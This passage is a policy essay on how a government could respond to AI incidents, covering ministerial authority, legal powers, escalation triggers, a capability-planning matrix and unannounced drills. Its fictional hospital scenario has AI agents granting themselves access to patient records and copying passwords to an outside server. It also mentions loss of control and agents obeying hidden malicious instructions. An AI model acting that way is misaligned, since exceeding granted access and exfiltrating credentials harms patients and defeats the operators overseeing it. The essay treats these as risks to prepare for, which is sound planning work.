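| Reversal | Reconnect three hospitals, then the rest, once independent evaluators have checked the repair |

When the trigger condition occurs, the cyber agency's duty officer has to phone the minister and recommend disconnection. The minister can refuse, but has to give a reason.

The holder should be a person, because several organisations can share responsibility for a subject even when none of them can give an order. In October 2026 the British government told its digital department, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute to develop ways of containing incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Someone still has to decide when to use the methods these three bodies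 develop.

Britain has settled this more clearly for other emergencies. In June 2026 a minister said that the energy department would lead on a national power cut from assessment to recovery, and that the Cabinet Office's leadership role in the largest crises was now part of official doctrine (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The UK Government also says its internal plans for catastrophic risks include indicative thresholds for the Cabinet Office to take over, along with the data it would expect to need. In November the prime minister announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair. The committee could decide in advance who would make each decision, though it would be too slow to make the first one itself if an incident began overnight.

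### The power to act, and its limits

A minister can disconnect the agents only if the law or a contract allows it. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded in September 2025 that the UK government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. A year later the government rejected a legal "kill switch". It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. This is a good argument against relying on a national ban to stop a foreign or open-weight model, but a much weaker one against a power to disconnect agents from hospitals, because that order takes effect on the hospitals' own computers, wherever the model runs.

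In October 2026 ministers said they would strengthen a cybersecurity bill to deal with AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, complained that the announcement included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The government tabled an amendment a week later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

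Commentators disagree about how far the amendment goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a loss of oversight or control of an agent. Either version would help officials find out what happened, but they would still need authority to disconnect something.

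Leaders can also abuse emergency powers. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* points out that many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks. A governor who declared an AI emergency under such a law might be able to suspend regulations or take over private property. The institute wants the law to list which powers apply to AI incidents. It also wants declarations to depend on verifiable findings and to lapse unless the legislature approves them within a short period, such as 14 days. Pennsylvania's voters set a limit of 21 days in 2021, but only after the pandemic led to a dispute over their governor's powers.

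Having no rules doesn't prevent abuse either. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the Cato Institute argues that the US executive can already impose serious sanctions on an AI company without set thresholds or published reasons.

The 72-hour hospital order would respect most of these limits but conflicts with one. The Cato Institute does not think a company's internal warning should justify emergency powers without independent scrutiny, which might take a day. For a short, reversible order, the team could reasonably accept Larkfield's own report, since a company has little to gain from announcing that it has lost control of its product. Renewing the order or taking any harsher measure, such as seizing a data centre, should require an independent finding.

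### A trigger that people can check

People will dispute any threshold. Officials in RAND's European exercises spent much of their time debating whether they faced a crisis at all, and a company may deny crossing a threshold if doing so would cost it money. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response on ten documented incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lesser alert and three for neither. Ten cases are too few to show how often such criteria would fail, but the test exposed two faults in existing rules.

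Most legal triggers require harm to have happened already. Under California's law, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By the time that harm occurs, the thief could have made many copies. Gomez and colleagues propose escalating immediately if somebody steals a model's weights, if a model helps a user with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or if a developer loses control of its system.

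The other fault is that the rules assess incidents one at a time, so a hospital with a misbehaving agent seems to have a local computer problem. European financial rules instead require firms to add together related incidents with the same root cause. They also use countable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption. The hospital trigger similarly combines reports from different hospitals and depends on a change that technicians can see in their logs.

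The trigger should not depend on who or what caused the problem. The American definition of a control incident excludes an agent that followed malicious instructions hidden in a document, according to National Law Review. A night technician can't make that distinction, though it is useful in a later investigation. When attackers disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, the government took some services offline before it knew who was responsible, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

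People can dispute even a countable condition, for example by saying that the second hospital misread its logs. The team should therefore decide in advance who settles such disputes. In this example, the duty officer settles them and should phone the minister when in doubt, because an unnecessary call does little harm.

Reports also have to arrive in time. Britain's cybersecurity bill would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That could be too late if a minister has to decide within hours, so the hospitals would need a separate agreement to phone within the hour.

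### Choosing what to build

A government can't write a separate plan for every possible AI incident, so it also has to choose capabilities that would help in many of them. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues adapted a four-step method from defence planning for this purpose.

1. Planners collect very different scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues use four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Each class has three dimensions with two possible values. For cyberattacks, these are whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether it acts without human approval. This gives 2³ = 8 combinations, and planners look for a scenario to fit each one.
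2. They define each capability as an action on a target, such as "cut off × deployed systems".
3. For each scenario and capability, they answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates. Does the scenario create a need for the capability? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it?
4. They rate the capability's effectiveness from 1 (negligible) to 3 (major), and its side effects from 1 (low) to 3 (severe).

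Planners do not have to estimate how likely each scenario is. They also choose the dimensions beforehand, which makes it harder to end up with a set like the one American planners produced after 2001, in which twelve of the fifteen scenarios were attacks.

A government can then apply different rules to the same ratings. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without causing severe side effects:

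no-regret score = number of scenarios where *A* = 1, *E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2,

where *A* is 1 if the scenario creates a need for the capability and 0 if it doesn't, *E* is effectiveness and *X* is side effects. A stricter rule counts only decisive help, with *E* = 3 and *X* ≤ 2.

The matrix below uses invented ratings, with effectiveness first and side effects second. A dash means the capability isn't needed in that scenario.

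| Capability | Agents disrupt hospitals | Criminals attack banks with an open-weight model | A company's chatbot helps users make a biological weapon | No-regret score | Decisive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate × crisis team | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cut off × a company's deployed AI | 3, 2 | – | 3, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluate × AI model | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Shut down × data centres | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |

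The crisis team ranks first under the no-regret rule because it helps a little in every scenario. It scores zero under the decisive rule because coordination alone does not stop an agent. Cutting off deployed AI helps in fewer scenarios but can end two of the crises. A government with money for two capabilities might sensibly choose these, although neither would help the banks much.

Shutting down data centres scores zero because the side effects are severe. But Mengesha and colleagues also have an insurance rule, under which they count very severe scenarios where a capability helps and has no substitute, whatever its side effects. A scenario in which Larkfield's agents were spreading worldwide and nobody could cancel their passwords could count in favour of shutting down data centres under that rule. A capability that scores zero may therefore still be worth having, with restrictions on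 its use.

"No-regret" is also a slightly misleading name, because the scoring counts financial cost only as a low side effect. A capability that costs £1 billion can therefore score as well as one that costs £10,000. The choice of scenarios affects the result too. If planners added three more attacks with open-weight models and kept the same ratings for each, the crisis team would help in all six scenarios, while cutting off deployed AI would help in only two.

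### A small pilot and a secret assessment

Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on only 13 of their 65 capabilities, and rated each of those at most twice. The research team gave the ratings itself rather than using a large panel of experts or officials. A full matrix with 28 scenarios would have 65 × 28 = 1,820 combinations, each needing several judgements. The method also does not produce triggers, so a team using it still needs the one-page decision.

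The pilot's results are therefore mostly useful as questions to investigate. Getting institutions to work together scored well under most rules, but was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, against 32% for containing deployed systems. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If this is right, a government that builds half of them may get much less than half the benefit. Suppose each of the 12 works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them work is

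0.9¹² ≈ 28%.

The UK has assessed far more of its capabilities, but it was checking how prepared its government was, whereas the pilot looked at what a government would need. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials held sessions on all 23 national response capabilities for the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, and a dedicated team challenged the conclusions for the first time.

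The British assessment measured preparedness against reasonable worst-case scenarios, the approach that left Britain with one main pandemic scenario before Covid-19. Officials are reviewing the risk assessment method and considering several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. Many of the 23 capabilities would probably help in an AI incident even if no scenario mentioned AI, since hospitals need backup systems whether an AI agent or a burst pipe has disabled their computers. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the national risk register treats AI as a long-term trend rather than a possible sudden emergency, and that no organisation is clearly responsible for working out which AI capabilities the whole government needs.

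The government has published no ratings from the assessment, so outsiders cannot tell which capabilities are weak. Some secrecy is reasonable, because the ratings could help an attacker. The government could still publish how many serious gaps it found and how many it had closed by the following year.

### Three days at the hospitals

The incident below is fictional and begins at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday.

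| Hour | What happens | Settled beforehand | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technician sees a Larkfield agent give itself access to patient records | The hospital disconnects its own agents and phones the cyber agency | Whether this is only a local fault |
| 1 | The agency asks every hospital to look for the same change | The message and the contact list | How much to tell Larkfield |
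| 3 | A second hospital finds the change, and the health minister does not answer the phone | The trigger and the deputy | Whether the second report is reliable |
| 4 | The interior minister orders disconnection | The legal order and the clerks on call | Whether to wait, and which hospitals to exempt |
| 10 | Evaluators find that agents have copied passwords to an outside server | The prime minister takes over if another sector is at risk | Whether to warn the public and other countries |
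| 30 | Larkfield says it has repaired the fault | Evaluators test the repair, then three hospitals reconnect | Whether three hospitals are enough of a test |
| 76 | The order expires, 72 hours after the minister gave it | Renewal requires an independent finding | Whether the remaining risk justifies renewal |

The interior minister has to make the hardest early decision, which is whether to disconnect the agents. Larkfield tells her that a faulty update caused the problem and asks for two more hours to fix it. She has been awake for 20 minutes and does not normally deal with hospitals. According to the prepared estimate, disconnection would postpone about 600 operations a day, but it is 6 a.m. and few of them start before eight. She can therefore disconnect the agents now, while disrupting few operations, and let Larkfield prove its explanation before the operating theatres open.

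One hospital then tells her that its night staff can't order medicines for intensive care by hand, though the plan had assumed that every hospital could. She exempts the intensive care ward and asks a technician to watch its agent until the day shift arrives. Officials couldn't have planned for this exemption because nobody knew about the problem, but the plan gave her enough time to deal with it.

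By hour 10 the prepared option no longer covers the whole incident. Somebody may be able to use the copied passwords to get into the computer systems of pharmacies or ambulance services, and the server may be in another country. Officials need contacts at the cloud company and at foreign agencies. Mengesha and colleagues recommend checking these relationships before a crisis and choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis, and neither step costs much.

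The rules for reconnecting protect hospitals from the pressure to return to normal. Larkfield and hundreds of patients waiting for operations would prefer every hospital to be reconnected at hour 30.

The technical parts of this plan could be out of date within months. For example, Larkfield might release agents that no longer use passwords, and cancelling passwords would then not stop them. The other parts should last longer, because the minister's legal power and the rule about her deputy do not depend on the model. A technician could test the disconnection at one hospital whenever Larkfield releases a new version, while officials review the rest of the plan every year and after every change of minister. The scenarios also need regular review. Mengesha and colleagues criticise the American list from the mid-2000s because it kept shaping planning long after the threats had changed.

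### Rehearsing with the people who will decide

The team can use the same incident as the script for a drill. The actual ministers should take part, with their own phones and the real legal order. If advisers play the ministers, the drill can't show whether the interior minister knows she is the deputy.

At least some drills should come without notice. A scheduled exercise can test how well a minister makes decisions when she has set aside the time, but only an unannounced call can test whether anyone can reach her. The call can take half an hour or less. Such calls could have revealed that Services Australia might not open an urgent email for more than a day, or that Northern Ireland's crisis hub had almost no volunteers.

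Unannounced drills need limits. Ministers could agree to a two-month period in which a call may come at any time, and the caller should begin by saying that it is a drill. The technical test should not disconnect a working hospital, but it can use a copy of the system or a single ward with extra staff. The scenario should also change between drills, and in some of them the right answer should be to leave the agents connected, because otherwise ministers may learn to approve disconnection every time.

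Each finding then needs an owner, a budget and a deadline. In the fictional case, one finding would be that a hospital could not order intensive-care medicines by hand. The owner might be the hospital's chief operating officer, with £60,000 for training and extra night staff, and a deadline of 1 March. The finding should stay open until the ward has worked a night shift without its AI agent. A new document should not be enough to close it, because American agencies responded to years of biological exercises mainly by writing new plans.

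Someone outside the team should check the list. The Cabinet Office is developing independent panels to examine Britain's preparations for its most serious risks, and ran a pilot in December 2025. Such a panel could ask to watch the night shift at work instead of relying on the training manual.

### Whether response displaces prevention

Drills could take money and staff away from preventing incidents. This concern is realistic, since American voters rewarded disaster relief but not preparedness, and Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy put coping with mass illness ahead of stopping it. Companies might also release riskier systems if they expect governments to deal with the consequences.

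Some capabilities help both to prevent incidents and to respond to them. Independent evaluators can test Larkfield's agents before hospitals buy them as well as after an incident, and the logs that set off the trigger can also reveal weaknesses when there is no incident. Britain's central monitoring service has helped to cut the time officials take to fix known weaknesses in their systems from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Faster repairs may prevent incidents that would otherwise reach ministers.

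Where the two compete, the team should compare them directly. After each drill, it could ask what would have made the decision unnecessary. It might find that Larkfield's agents never needed permission to change their own access rights. Removing that permission could cost less than keeping clerks on call at every hospital, and would protect patients better. The team should still keep a way to disconnect the agents, because the next fault may be one nobody has thought of.

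### Testing whether the preparation works

The Cabinet Office has trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023, including over 155 of the most senior. Attendance is easy to count, but it does not show that people decide better after training. It would be useful to know whether those trained now act faster or more sensibly than colleagues who have not had the training.

Before the first drill, the hospital team could write down how long they expect ministers to take from the first report to a decision. Suppose they predict three hours and the drill takes eleven. They fix the contact list and the legal order, and the same people take four hours in a second drill. The participants may have been faster simply because they remembered the scenario.

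The team should therefore run the drill again with new staff and different details. If the newcomers take five hours, most of the improvement probably comes from the better arrangements, which will remain when staff change again. If they take ten, most of it probably came from what the first group had learned. The team should also record whether each group made a reasonable choice, since a quick decision can still be wrong.

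A larger programme could include a proper comparison. A government can randomly decide which regional health authorities prepare first. Suppose six out of twelve authorities receive the new arrangements this year and the other six next year. All twelve take part in the same surprise drill before the second group starts. If the preparation made no difference, the chance that the six prepared authorities would take the six fastest places is

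1 ÷ C(12, 6) = 1 ÷ 924 ≈ 0.1%,

where C(12, 6) is the number of ways to choose six authorities from twelve. With only six authorities, three in each group, the equivalent chance would be 1 in 20, so a small trial could easily mislead.

A drill still leaves out the real danger and most of the politics, so the team should record the same times in real incidents, including minor ones. Services Australia took nine days to get the news of the Medicare incident from its inbox to the prime minister's office. If officials had written down beforehand that they expected this to take one day, they could have measured how far their arrangements fell short.
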